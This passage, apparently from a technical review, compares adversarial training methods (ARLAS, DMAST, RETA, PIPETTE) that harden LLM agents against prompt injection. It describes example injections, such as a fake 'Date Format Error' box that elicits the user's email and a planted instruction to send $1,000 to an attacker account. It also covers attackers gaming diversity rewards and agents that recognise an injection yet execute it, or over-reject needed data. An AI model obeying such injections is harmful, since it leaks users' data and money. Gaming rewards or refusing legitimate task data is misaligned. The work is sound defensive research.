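| None | 55% | 19% | 6.3% | 38% |
| Tasks only | 48% | 19% | 8.0% | 59% |
| SPAG | 45% | 16% | 5.4% | 50% |
| ARLAS without population | 41% | 15% | 6.6% | 55% |
| Automated red-teaming | 39% | 15% | 6.5% | 57% |
| ARLAS | 34% | 12% | 5.4% | 56% |

(ARLAS's result against its own attacker is 34% in this comparison and 37% in the previous one. The standard errors, over three training runs, are 2 and 4 points.)

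The average in the third column covers the attackers from ARLAS, ARLAS without the population, SPAG and the original model. ARLAS's own attacker accounts for three quarters of the fall in this average from 19% to 12%. The other three attackers succeeded in about 7% of episodes on average against the original agent and 5% against the ARLAS agent. ARLAS's attacker was the strongest in the test, and only the ARLAS agent had trained against earlier versions of it.

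Removing the population raised the ASR against the ARLAS attacker from 34% to 41%, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that remembering old attacks matters. But the change also affected the attacker. Against the original Gemma, the attacker trained without a population succeeded in 11% of episodes, compared with 55% for the one trained with it. The agent trained without a population may therefore have ended up weaker because its opponents were weaker, not because it forgot old attacks. Training both agents against the same sequence of attackers could separate the two explanations.

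The comparison with automated red-teaming comes closest here to testing whether the attacker needs to learn. The gap is 5 points against the ARLAS attacker, with a standard error of 2 points on each figure. This is suggestive, but there were only three runs, and the two methods differ in more than whether the attacker's weights change.

ARLAS's large gains against its own attacker did not carry over to AgentDojo, a more impartial test because none of the methods had trained on it. ARLAS lowered Gemma's ASR there from 6.3% to 5.4%, the same as SPAG, and raised task completion from 24.4% to 25.8%. Qwen's ASR fell from 1.6% to 1.4%. Gemma's 0.9-point drop amounts to fewer than ten of the benchmark's several hundred attacked cases. The low starting rates left little room for improvement, and an agent that has only practised protecting personal details on web pages may not have learned much about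 refusing a bank transfer.

Wang and colleagues also report that the attacks became more varied during training. They converted each injection into a numerical representation of its meaning and found that the average distance between injections grew. They calculated this average over the injections from every stage so far, which suits a system where the agent trains against all of them. But the distance can also grow when only the wording or topic changes, so the increase is weak evidence that the attacker discovered new strategies.

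### DMAST: attacking the screenshot as well as the text

ARLAS agents read a simplified text version of each page. Many web agents also look at a screenshot, which gives an attacker another way to attack them. *Dual-Modality Multi-Stage Adversarial Safety Training* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with ARLAS, extends co-training to such agents with a method called DMAST.

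The DMAST attacker writes styled HTML and chooses where on the page to put it. The browser then redraws the page, so the same injection appears in both the screenshot and the text version. In one example, the user asks the agent to pick a date and submit a form. The attacker covers the form with a box headed "Date Format Error" that asks for an email address, and the agent types in the user's email address.

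Before training anything, Liu, Li and colleagues compared injections in the text, in the screenshot, and in both. They ran 1,000 episodes per condition on MiniWob++, a set of small web exercises, with Gemma 3 27B as both attacker and agent. The agent leaked data in 24.1% of episodes when the injection was only in the text, 34.4% when it was only in the screenshot, and 35.7% when it was in both. The 1.3-point difference between attacking both channels and attacking the screenshot alone is within the margin of error. The results therefore support training on visual attacks more than they support the idea that coordinated attacks are especially dangerous.

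Training has three stages, with Gemma 3 27B as teacher and Gemma 3 12B as student.

DMAST's imitation stage resembles ARLAS's warm-up. The teacher played 4,000 episodes with an attacker and 4,000 without, and the student learned from 7,278 successful steps across both roles. The episodes without an attacker are meant to keep the student from becoming too defensive.

The next stage teaches the agent to carry on as if there were no attack. Liu, Li and colleagues took successful runs without attacks and had the teacher attack the page at every step, keeping the original action as the correct one. A model they call the oracle, which could see both the clean and attacked pages, then wrote a few sentences of reasoning that led to this action. Under a rule they call zero acknowledgment, the oracle had to name the goal and the relevant buttons or fields without mentioning the attack or anything suspicious.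 Training raises the probability of the oracle's reasoning $c$ followed by the original action $a$, given the attacked page $o'$, with a penalty for drifting from the original model.

Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning takes the opposite approach and trains the agent to point out the injection in its reasoning. Liu, Li and colleagues believe that an agent that thinks only about its task is immune to distraction. They did not compare task-only reasoning with reasoning that mentions the attack, so it is unclear which works better. An agent trained never to acknowledge an attack also seems less likely to warn its user about one.

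The final stage co-trains the attacker and agent with GRPO, using the same rewards as ARLAS. It ran for ten iterations, each with 48 tasks and 16 episodes per task. DMAST changes the population scheme in two ways to address the weaknesses described earlier. First, at least half of the agent's groups face the newest attacker, and each older version appears about half as often as the next newer one. Second, all 16 episodes in a group face the same attacker, so differences in reward within the group no longer depend on which attacker each episode drew.

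Unlike ARLAS, DMAST uses a single set of weights for both attacker and defender, with a different prompt for each role. Sharing weights halves the memory needed, but it also means that anyone who receives the finished agent receives a trained attacker. Liu, Li and colleagues suggest that learning to write attacks helps the model recognise them, but they did not test a version with separate models.

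### What each DMAST stage contributed

The tests used 28 held-out MiniWob++ exercises and about 100 tasks from VisualWebArena, a benchmark with more realistic tasks and larger websites. The attacker in every test was Gemma 3 27B, which had not been trained to attack.

| Agent | MiniWob++ ASR | MiniWob++ UA | VisualWebArena ASR | VisualWebArena UA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original Gemma 3 12B | 18.9% | 14.0% | 41.2% | 6.2% |
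| After imitation | 16.8% | 19.5% | 36.4% | 5.1% |
| After the oracle stage | 15.3% | 23.3% | 36.7% | 8.2% |
| After co-training (full DMAST) | 10.8% | 25.7% | 21.4% | 10.2% |
| Automated red-teaming | 14.6% | 21.8% | 30.9% | 8.2% |
| Security prompt, no training | 7.4% | 15.3% | 8.2% | 3.1% |
| DMAST with security prompt | 4.5% | 25.0% | 7.2% | 8.2% |

In DMAST, as in ARLAS, most of the security gain came from reinforcement learning. On VisualWebArena, the attack success rate fell by 20 points, about 15 of them due to reinforcement learning. The supervised stages mainly helped the agent complete tasks in MiniWoB++.

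The oracle stage may reduce the amount of reinforcement learning needed without changing the final results much, although Liu, Li and colleagues call it necessary. In their ablation on MiniWob++, going straight from imitation to co-training gave an ASR of 13.4% after five iterations, compared with 11.0% for the full method. After ten iterations, ASR was 11.2% without the oracle stage and 10.8% with it, while UA was 23.8% without it and 25.7% with it. Both differences at ten iterations are within the margin of error.

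DMAST's most awkward result is that a security prompt telling the untrained model to be careful gave a lower ASR than all three stages of training, by 13 points on VisualWebArena. Liu, Li and colleagues reply that the prompt makes the agent refuse to act, citing its UA of 3.1% on VisualWebArena. That is about three completed tasks, against six for the original model and ten for DMAST, and these counts are too small to settle the matter. The evidence for training is stronger on MiniWob++, where the prompted model completed 15.3% of tasks, about as many as the original, while DMAST completed 25.7%. Combining the prompt with training gave the lowest ASR on each benchmark and kept most of the gain in completed tasks, so it is the obvious choice for a developer.

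According to its abstract, DMAST doubled task completion on unfamiliar tasks. On VisualWebArena, completion rose from 6.2% to 10.2%, which is less than double, and with about 100 tasks the increase could be chance. The fall in attack success rate from 41.2% to 21.4% is large enough to be convincing.

However, that fall measures resistance to an attacker that could see the page and the agent's earlier actions but did not learn about the agent from one episode to the next. Liu, Li and colleagues did test their own attacker and agent against each other at different stages of training. After ten iterations, the agent completed 31.2% of tasks against the original attacker, up from 19.6%, and leaked data in 4.9% of episodes, down from 7.1%. The attacker after five iterations was about three times as successful as the original one. By the tenth, it had specialised in getting past trained agents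 and was less successful against the original model than it had been earlier. This specialisation is a reason to keep older attackers in the population.

Attacks also became more varied in wording over the ten iterations, with fewer repeated phrases. Some of that variety came from ten social-engineering techniques written by people, such as posing as an authority or applying emotional pressure. The attacker's prompt included one of these at random. Wang and colleagues had presented ARLAS as a way to avoid such hand-designed attack patterns.

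Both systems train on a fixed set of tasks, and a task stops being useful once the agent always completes it. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) adds a third model that writes new tasks. It runs the training inside a language model that simulates websites, so no one has to build a working site for each task. The attacker makes one injection per trajectory, and the agent trains on clean tasks, new attacks and attacks from earlier rounds. Against Kimi-K3, a much stronger model that was not used in training, the agent's completion rate rose from 23.0% to 30.7%.

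## Attacking a frozen model first, then training the defender (RETA)

RETA, released by He and colleagues in June 2026, trains the attacker first and then the agent, whereas ARLAS and DMAST train them together. In Stage I, the attacker learns to write injections against the frozen, undefended agent, and RETA saves every injection that works. In Stage II, the agent trains on the saved injections by reinforcement learning. He and colleagues call this adversarial reinforcement learning, but it is not co-training because the attacker never trains against the defended agent.

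Training the attacker first prevents the two models from cycling, because the attacker has finished before the agent starts to change. The saved attacks cover the attacker's whole training run, so the agent trains against early attacks as well as late ones without the store of past attackers that ARLAS needs.

Stage I only searches for weaknesses in the undefended agent. If Stage II fixes those but leaves a subtler one, no training attack will expose it. The saved attacks also become less useful for training as the agent improves, because the security reward gives no learning signal once the agent resists the injection in every attempt in a group.

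### How Stage I collects attacks

The attacker starts by imitating six simple attack templates, such as a fake system message or a false claim that the task is complete. Against the undefended agent, these templates succeed in 6% to 17% of cases. The attacker then trains for 250 steps on the 560 attacked cases of AgentDyn. For each case, it reads the agent's context and the injected task, then writes a short plan and an injection. The software inserts the injection into the data channel, and the frozen agent finishes the run.

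Each attempt earns rewards for carrying out the injected task (weight 0.5), using an unfamiliar strategy (0.3), and writing the plan in the required format (0.2).

RETA includes a diversity reward because an attacker that has found one working trick can keep earning the success reward by rewording it. In a pilot run, RL-Hammer's successful injections clustered around two templates, and an agent fine-tuned on them became more vulnerable to a different family of attacks. Two texts can share almost no words and still use the same trick, so He and colleagues compare descriptions of the strategies instead of the wording.

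### The diversity reward

A small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, reads each injection and writes a strategy record, which consists of a short name and an explanation of how the text redirects the agent. An embedding model turns each explanation into a vector $x_i$ of length 1. These vectors form the columns of a matrix $X$. Dictionary learning then looks for a small set of reusable components, called primitives, that can rebuild all the records:

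$$\min_{V,\,A}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert X - VA \rVert_F^2 + \alpha \lVert A \rVert_{1,1} \quad \text{with } \lVert v_j \rVert_2 \le 1 \text{ for every } j.$$

The columns $v_j$ of $V$ are the primitives, 32 of them in RETA, and each column of $A$ gives the amount of each primitive in one record. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second sums the absolute values of the entries of $A$, which favours using few primitives per record, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly. The limit on the length of $v_j$ prevents the optimization from lowering this penalty by making the primitives longer and the amounts smaller.

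Suppose there are only two primitives, $v_1 = (1, 0, 0)$ for declaring the task finished and $v_2 = (0, 1, 0)$ for disguising the injected task as an item on a to-do list. An injection that uses both tricks might have the vector $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$, which is $0.8\,v_1 + 0.6\,v_2$. A record at $(0, 0, 1)$ describes something that no combination of the two primitives can express.

The primitives are only vectors, so He and colleagues find the five records that contribute most to each one and have a language model summarise them as a name and a description. When the attacker writes a new injection, a similar fit selects the primitives that best rebuild its record. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, reads their descriptions and rates from 1 to 5 how completely they explain the new attack. The explainability score (ES) and the diversity reward are

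$$\text{ES} = \frac{\text{rating} - 1}{4}, \qquad r_{\text{div}} = 1 - \text{ES}.$$

Here are three possible injections for the bill-paying agent, with invented ratings. The dictionary already contains the trick of declaring the task finished.

| Injection | Rating | ES | Diversity reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Says the bill is paid and the next job is to send $1,000 to account 9023 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
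| Does the same, and adds that the bank has already approved the transfer | 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Reads like minutes of a meeting that treated the $1,000 as part of the bill | 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Every 50 steps, the software rebuilds the dictionary. It keeps the records of the original templates that worked and adds each successful new attack whose ES was below 0.5 when it appeared. If the meeting minutes work, their record enters the dictionary, and repeating the trick later earns little reward. Any of the three texts that succeeds goes into the Stage II training set, whatever its diversity reward.

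RETA gives the diversity reward even when the attack fails. This may help when every attempt in a group fails, because the reward still encourages the attacker to try something new. But it also rewards odd text that could never hijack anything. *PIPETTE* (He et al.) changes this rule so that only successful attacks earn a reward for new strategies.

The evidence that the diversity reward improves the defence is thin. He et al. ran Stage I with and without this reward, split each run into five phases, and trained a fresh defender on each phase's attacks. They tested the defenders on ChatInject, an attack that imitates the markers separating the parts of a conversation. They also measured how well a fixed reference dictionary explained each phase's attacks.

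| Run | ES, first phase | ES, last phase | ASR, first phase | ASR, last phase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without diversity reward | 0.797 | 0.860 | 20% | 25% |
| With diversity reward | 0.777 | 0.659 | 50% | 20% |

The reward pushed the attacker away from familiar strategies. The link to security is less clear, since the last defenders' ASRs differ by only 5 points. In the first phase, the two runs had nearly the same ES, yet their defenders' ASRs differed by 30 points, so something other than strategy coverage must have a large effect on ASR.

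### Three rewards for the defender

Before reinforcement learning, the agent is fine-tuned on 2,000 examples to write out its reasoning. To create these examples, He et al. ran the six templates against the undefended agent and kept the runs in which it completed both the injected task and the user task. The undefended model then rewrote these runs as safe ones, with reasoning before each tool call.

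In Stage II, the agent starts from a saved context that contains an injection and acts until the run ends. The opening is prepared, but everything afterwards depends on the agent's own actions. The finished trajectory earns three rewards:

- The security reward is 1 if the agent has not carried out the injected task, and 0 otherwise.
- The utility reward is 1 if the agent has completed the user task, and 0 otherwise.
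- The reasoning reward is the average score that Qwen3-14B gives the agent's reasoning over all its steps.

At each step, the judge scores the agent's reasoning on two checks, each worth 0.5. The first is whether the reasoning identifies any content in the latest tool output that tries to redirect the agent. The second is whether the planned tool calls are "derivable from $t_u$ alone", where $t_u$ is the user task, and don't depend on instructions in retrieved content. For the planted line in bill.txt, good reasoning would point out the $1,000 request, note that the user asked for one bill to be paid, and plan only that payment.

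He and colleagues call this task-alignment reasoning. They argue that an attacker can reword an injection endlessly but cannot change the user's request, so the request is a more stable basis for deciding what to do. Unlike Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning, which supplies the reasoning as target text, RETA's reinforcement learning lets the agent choose its own words and rewards whatever passes the checks.

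The security and utility rewards each have a weight of 1, and the reasoning reward has a weight of 0.5. Every Stage II run contains an attack. Clean runs, which have no attack, only help to choose which saved version of the agent to keep.

### GDPO on four attempts

With three rewards, a developer could add them up and apply GRPO to the total. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, showed that this loses information. If two attempts earn totals of 0 and 1, GRPO gives them the same advantages as if they had earned 0 and 2, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference. Their method, group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation (GDPO), normalises each reward separately within the group and adds up the results afterwards. With RETA's weights, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

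$$A_i = \hat{A}_i^{\text{sec}} + \hat{A}_i^{\text{utl}} + 0.5\,\hat{A}_i^{\text{reason}},$$

where each $\hat{A}$ comes from the usual GRPO formula applied to one reward. GDPO then rescales the advantages over the whole training batch so that their size doesn't grow with the number of rewards.

Suppose the agent attempts the poisoned bill task four times, with these rewards (the reasoning scores are invented):

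| Attempt | Security | Utility | Reasoning | GRPO on the weighted total | GDPO before rescaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pays only the bill | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | +1.73 | +2.44 |
| Pays the bill and sends $1,000 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.58 | −1.02 |
| Stops after reading the file | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.58 | −0.71 |
| Stops after checking the balance | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.58 | −0.71 |

GRPO gives the theft and the two early stops the same advantage, as an all-or-nothing reward would. GDPO distinguishes them by computing an advantage for each reward and adding the results. The security rewards are 1, 0, 1 and 1, so the theft's security advantage is −1.73, or 1.73 standard deviations below the mean. Its utility advantage is +1, because it is one of two attempts that paid the bill, and its weighted reasoning advantage is −0.29, for a total of −1.02.

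The theft scores worst because it was the rarer failure in this group, not because it does more harm. If two attempts had paid the thief as well as the bill and only one had stopped early, GDPO would give −0.71 to each theft and −1.02 to the early stop. A developer who considers theft worse than an unpaid bill would have to set the weights to reflect that.

The two outcome rewards can also cancel out. If every attempt either stops early or completes both tasks, each earns exactly one of the two rewards, so the security and utility advantages sum to zero. Only the reasoning reward then affects the update, even if its scores barely differ.

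He and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO and two other algorithms in the same training pipeline. With GDPO, the agent's reward rose fastest and reached the highest final value. On ChatInject, its ASR was 2.4%, against 5.6% to 8.8% for the other three. Its utility under attack (UA) was 57.0%, within the others' range of 53.8% to 62.0%, so GDPO's advantage was in security.

### RETA on AgentDojo

He and colleagues trained one defender from Qwen3-4B and another from Llama-3.1-8B. They trained only on AgentDyn's shopping, GitHub and daily-life tasks, and tested on AgentDojo's four original suites, with 97 clean tasks, 420 static attack cases and 40 adaptive ones. None of the five static attack families in the test was a starting template for the attacker. The adaptive figures are averages over six attacks: Tree of Attacks with Pruning, a search over predefined rewriting strategies, genetic search,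 AutoInject, RL-Hammer and PISmith.

| Model and defence | Adaptive ASR | Adaptive UA | Static ASR | Static UA | BU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, none | 32.1% | 57.5% | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, Meta SecAlign | 12.5% | 69.2% | 3.5% | 58.5% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, RETA | 2.9% | 55.8% | 2.9% | 59.2% | 60.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 14.2% | 47.1% | 13.5% | 33.0% | 48.5% |
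| Llama-3.1-8B, Meta SecAlign | 5.0% | 47.9% | 2.7% | 35.1% | 46.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RETA | 3.8% | 49.2% | 1.8% | 36.3% | 45.4% |

RETA had the lowest average ASR of all the defences tested, on both models and against both static and adaptive attacks. On static attacks, its lead over Meta SecAlign was about one percentage point or less. The gap was largest on Qwen under adaptive attack, where RETA's average ASR was 2.92% and Meta SecAlign's was 12.5%.

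That gap came with a loss of utility. In 240 attacked runs (six attacks on each of 40 cases), RETA's agent carried out the injected task in 7 and Meta SecAlign's in 30, but RETA's agent completed the user's task in 134 and Meta SecAlign's in 166. Meta SecAlign's agent therefore completed the user's task and resisted the attack in at least 136 runs (166 minus the 30 hijacked runs), while RETA's did so in at most 134. By that combined measure, Meta SecAlign, the cheaper method, did at least as well on Qwen. RETA is still the better choice for a developer who fears a hijack much more than an unfinished task.

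On clean data, RETA's Qwen agent completed 59 of 97 tasks, one fewer than the undefended model and four fewer than Meta SecAlign. The Llama agent completed 44, compared with 47 undefended and 45 with Meta SecAlign. These differences are too small to rank the defences. *PIPETTE* reports a benign utility (BU) of 40.2% for the undefended Llama on 97 clean AgentDojo tasks, or 39 tasks, eight fewer than in the RETA paper.

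### Transfer and running costs

To see whether the defence worked with unfamiliar tools, He and colleagues ran static attacks from two other benchmarks on the Qwen agent. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), the ASR was 58.6% undefended, 16.2% with Meta SecAlign and 9.1% with RETA. On InjecAgent, the corresponding figures were 55.4%, 4.2% and 0.1%.

Three of ASB's five attack styles share names with templates that RETA's attacker imitated at the start, so the attacks were less new to the agent than the tools were. This overlap probably didn't matter much, because the ASR on the other two styles was about the same. The comparison also doesn't measure utility, which is a greater problem. Li and colleagues point out that ASB, like InjecAgent, tests only isolated steps, so an agent that had become reluctant to act on any tool output would score well on both.

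RETA also slows the agent down, because the agent writes out its reasoning before it acts. On clean AgentDojo tasks, runs took 2.1 to 2.7 times as long as with the undefended model, depending on the model and the suite. In the workspace suite, Qwen's average run went from 4.4 to 11.3 seconds and from about 18,400 to 34,000 tokens. Meta SecAlign added no time on Qwen. He et al. suggest training the agent to reason at length only when a tool output looks ambiguous.

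### What 40 cases can show

RETA's worst result on Qwen was an ASR of 7.5% under genetic search, or 3 of 40 cases. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard uncertainty range for proportions in small samples, runs from about 3% to 20%, so the true rate on similar cases could be above the 10% that He and colleagues give as the ceiling for every attack. Neither AutoInject nor RL-Hammer succeeded in any of the 40 cases, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9% for each.

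Genetic search succeeded against Meta SecAlign in 10 of the 40 cases, with an interval of about 14% to 40% that overlaps with RETA's. The difference is more convincing over all six attacks, with 7 hijacks for RETA and 30 for Meta SecAlign, and RETA had fewer under every attack. But the six attacks reused the same 40 cases, so the 240 runs provide less information than 240 independent runs would.

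The Llama results give less support. RETA's average was lower than Meta SecAlign's only because of genetic search, which succeeded twice against RETA and 8 times against Meta SecAlign. The other five attacks combined hijacked RETA's agent 7 times and Meta SecAlign's 4 times.

Other adaptive tests are small too. *SecPO* (2026), which proposes another trained defence, uses 80 of AgentDojo's 949 pairs. The 40 cases in He et al. cover about 4% of the benchmark.

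They also built a separate test set for each model, with ten cases from each suite. In every case, the undefended agent had fallen for at least one of the six starting templates, and they preferred cases where it could also complete the user task. This selection makes the test harder than a random sample. It may also favour RETA over defences trained on other attacks, because every case involves a weakness to the styles of attack that RETA's attacker first learned.

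The selection also shows how weak the adaptive attacks were. He and colleagues picked the 40 cases so that at least one of the six templates succeeded against the undefended agent in each, so trying the templates in turn would succeed in all 40. The adaptive attacks succeeded in only 17.5% to 57.5% of cases against the undefended Qwen, and in 2.5% to 35% against the undefended Llama. Because they did worse than six prepared texts, their results don't establish the limits of a defended agent.

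The small budget is part of the reason. RL-Hammer and PISmith had 80 queries per case, enough for five updates of the attacking model, whereas the original RL-Hammer attackers trained on tens of thousands of attempts. Genetic search had 200 queries and wrote its injections with a version of Qwen3-4B whose refusals had been removed. It succeeded in at most 25% of cases against Meta SecAlign, compared with 96% in Nasr and colleagues' test of a larger version of Meta SecAlign.

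*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) measured how the attacker's query budget affects robustness. Its most robust defender, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks at 150 queries but only 66% at the largest budget. If RETA's ASR rose similarly, its 2.92% average would understate the success rate of an attacker with more queries. The comparison with Meta SecAlign is fairer, because both defences faced the same attacks with the same budgets.

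### Naming the attack and obeying it

He et al. read through RETA's remaining failures and found two recurring problems. In one, which they call a reasoning–action mismatch, the agent wrote that the injected task was untrusted and then called the tool that carried it out.

Other researchers have seen similar behaviour. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) classifies agents' reasoning, with one category for recognising the risk without reacting to it. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) found that early reasoning shows whether an agent has noticed an injection, but not whether it will obey. In one banking run, by contrast, the early part of the agent's reasoning never mentioned a password or the injection, but the agent then changed the user's password as the attacker wanted.

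RETA's reasoning score, as He and colleagues define it, doesn't check for this mismatch, because the judge receives the reasoning, the agent's context and the user task, but not the tool call that follows. An agent that writes "I will pay only the bill" and then sends $1,000 to account 9023 can still get the full reasoning score. It loses the security reward, but that loss doesn't identify the step where the action departed from the plan.

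Normalising each reward separately can make the problem worse. Suppose all four attempts pay the bill but also send money to the attacker. The security rewards are all 0 and the utility rewards all 1, so neither has any effect. If one attempt has a reasoning score of 1 and the others 0.5, GDPO gives the first an advantage of +0.87 and makes all its actions more likely, including the payment to the attacker. He and colleagues kept the outcome rewards binary to avoid giving partial credit for describing an injection while executing it, but in a group like this one the reasoning reward gives that credit anyway.

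They propose rewarding each step's tool calls when they follow from both the user task and the preceding reasoning. A simpler remedy would be to reward reasoning only in runs that resist the attack. Liu and colleagues recommend this kind of condition when one reward is much easier to earn than another, because they found that a model may pursue the easier reward whatever its weight. This condition would leave the four attempts above with no learning signal, which is better than reinforcing a theft.

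### Rejecting data the task needs

In the second kind of failure, the agent resists the attack but also discards information it needs. He et al. found runs in which the agent treated everything from the data channel as unusable, even when the user's request depended on it. On clean data, it sometimes dropped a required detail or stopped with part of the task unfinished.

One would expect this from an agent that took the second reasoning check literally. In the bill task, the account and the amount appear only in the file, so the agent cannot derive a payment of $98.70 to account 4417 from the request alone. A strict reading of the check therefore rules out the payment the user wants, while a looser reading requires only that the request call for a payment of this kind and allows the details to come from the file. The outcome depends on how the judge interprets the check and how it is applied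 in the rewritten examples.

This conflict is common in the training tasks. *AutoDojo* sorts AgentDyn's 60 user tasks by how much the request leaves open. Only 18 are fully specified, while 30 leave some parameters open and 12 leave the choice of action open. On the strict reading, an agent could not complete the other 42 while passing the check at every step.

The utility reward opposes this pressure with twice the weight, and it seems to have prevented the worst outcome, an agent that rejects all outside data. RETA's Qwen agent still completed nearly as many clean AgentDojo tasks as the undefended model. In the banking suite, which includes the bill task, it completed 11 of 16 tasks, one more than before training, which an agent that rejected all outside data could not have done. In He and colleagues' supervised comparison, adding task-alignment reasoning also raised BU, from 49.5% to 54.6%,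 so the reasoning does not harm utility in general.

Another possible cause is that the agent gets no practice in finding a tool output harmless. Every run in Stage II contains an injection, and in the reasoning check the agent is asked to point out any attempt to redirect it, so it may come to expect an attack in every file. He and colleagues mixed clean tasks into the training runs for *PIPETTE*.

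The wording of the check probably contributes to the over-rejection, but He and colleagues did not test it separately. They attribute the failures to rewards that arrive only at the end of a run, and propose rewarding progress on the user's task at each decision. A direct test would be to retrain the agent with only the check reworded, so that the user's request must call for the action but retrieved data may supply its details.

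That rule would let the agent pay the bill, but it would protect less against false data. If an attacker replaced the utility's account number in the file with 9023, a payment to 9023 would satisfy the rule, because the user asked the agent to pay the bill and the file supplied the account number.

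## Why more successful attacks can train a weaker defender (PIPETTE)

RETA rewards its attacker for finding new strategies, on the theory that thousands of successful attacks may contain only a few lessons for the defender. *PIPETTE*, released by the same group in November 2026, tested this theory. It ran two published attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against an undefended Qwen3-4B on AgentDyn's 560 attacked cases and kept every injection that worked. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the cases and produced 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282, although it made twice as many attempts (32,000 against 16,000).

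They then trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection by reinforcement learning and tested both copies on 40 AgentDojo cases, using three attacks that neither had trained against: ChatInject, Tree of Attacks with Pruning and a genetic search. The last two made about 250 attempts per case. The most successful attack had an attack success rate (ASR) of 47.5% against the copy trained on the larger collection and 27.5% against the copy trained on the smaller one.

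### Four comparisons

He et al. repeated the comparison with Llama-3.1-8B and with supervised fine-tuning in place of reinforcement learning. The table gives the number of cases, out of 40, in which the most successful attack hijacked each agent.

| Model and training | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
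| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 6 | 8 |

PISmith's attacks produced the weaker defender in three of the four set-ups. The exception was supervised training on Qwen3-4B, where their defender was better by one case.

Only the first gap is large. On Llama the two collections were nearly the same size (1,783 injections from PISmith and 1,671 from RL-Hammer), so those rows barely test whether more attacks help. On Qwen, where the sizes differ a lot, training on the smaller collection gave a better result by eight cases in one comparison and a worse result by one case in the other. Even the 20-point gap has a 95% margin of error of about 21 points if we treat the two results as independent samples. The agent trained on RL-Hammer's attacks also completed fewer clean tasks (53 of 97, against 59), which may partly explain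 why it was hijacked less often.

These results are good evidence that the number of successful attacks poorly predicts how well they will train a defender. The stronger claim, that a larger collection can do harm, rests mainly on one pair of agents.

### One trick in many wordings

He et al. suggest that the cause is mode collapse, in which an attacker settles on one working trick and repeats it in new wording. GRPO makes the attacker more likely to produce texts like those that succeeded, and a trick that works on one task often works on others. For example, an attacker that has learned to declare the user's task finished can do so with a bill, a calendar entry and a hotel booking, and earn the full reward each time. This adds three injections to the collection but gives the defender only one trick to learn from.

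Training can encourage variety in both attackers, but only in the text they write. PISmith's entropy bonus acts on word choice, and Yin and colleagues designed it to shrink to a small base value once the average reward passes a threshold. Training therefore does little to encourage an attacker with one reliable trick to find another.

Wen and colleagues rewarded RL-Hammer for variety but found that it could earn the reward without changing its strategy. One version penalised overlapping wording, measured by BLEU, which counts shared word sequences. The average BLEU score fell from 0.56 to 0.02, while the attack still succeeded in every test case. For the injected task "Please unlock my front door", the attacker only put many words in capitals and rearranged the wording of its demand for a short answer.

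Another version rewarded distance between embeddings, the numerical representations of a text's meaning. The attacker began opening with irrelevant questions, such as why people in ancient civilisations wore socks to bed, and then used the same injection as before. A GPT-4o-mini judge also failed to detect the repetition. Its similarity rating for the attacks fell from 0.96 to 0.01, although Wen and colleagues read the attacks and saw that the underlying strategy had not changed.

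They also noticed that training with different random seeds could lead RL-Hammer to different strategies. A developer could therefore train several attackers and pool their injections. This would be a natural baseline for any more elaborate method, but PIPETTE's experiments do not include it.

Earlier work also measured variety in strategy separately from variety in text. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trained a prompt-injection attacker with a diversity reward over several steps, and scored the diversity of attack styles separately from the attacks' overall diversity.

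### Measuring strategy coverage

PIPETTE measures coverage with the strategy dictionary from RETA. A language model uses the dictionary to rate how fully known strategies explain a new injection, giving an explainability score (ES) from 0 to 1. In PIPETTE, one injection can have several strategy records, because a text may, for example, both declare the task finished and list the injected task as a to-do item.

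He and colleagues built up to nine dictionaries from each attacker's successful injections, one from those found in the first 25 training steps, another from those found in the first 50, and so on. They scored how well each dictionary explained ChatInject attacks, which none of the attackers had trained on. If an attacker kept finding strategies that other attacks also use, the score should rise from one dictionary to the next.

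RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama. PISmith's score stayed flat or slowly declined after the second dictionary. An attacker trained with PIPETTE's reward eventually reached about 0.60 on Qwen and 0.77 on Llama.

The downward drift in PISmith's score is odd because each dictionary draws on everything the attacker has found so far, so earlier strategies are never removed. He et al. suggest that repeated strategies dominate the fit. The dictionary has only 32 components, so common strategies can crowd out rare ones. The score therefore depends on how often a strategy appears as well as whether it appears.

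The evidence on coverage is also narrow. ChatInject is a single family of attacks built around imitation chat markers, so the scores provide little evidence about coverage of the attacks a genetic search might find. Nobody has compared the grader's ratings with human judgments. Wen and colleagues' experience with GPT-4o-mini is a reason to do so, though PIPETTE's grader has an easier task because it looks for named strategies and ignores the subject matter.

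### Does narrow coverage explain the gap?

Mode collapse would explain why 3,000 extra attacks add nothing to a defender's training, but not by itself why they would make the defender worse. One possible reason is that a training run has a fixed number of steps, so if one trick makes up most of the collection, the agent rarely practises against the others.

A developer could test this by training a separate defender on each of several equal-sized samples from one collection, some with many strategies and some with few. He and colleagues did not run such an experiment, and they say they have not established that low coverage is the sole cause. The earlier evidence is mixed. In the RETA paper, they trained defenders on two batches of attacks with nearly the same ES, and the resulting ASRs differed by 30 points.

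### Rewarding successful new strategies

PIPETTE has an attacking stage and a defending stage, run once each in that order, as in RETA. The attacker's coverage reward is

$$r_{\text{cov}} = \Phi_{t_{\text{adv}}}(\tau')\,(1 - \text{ES}).$$

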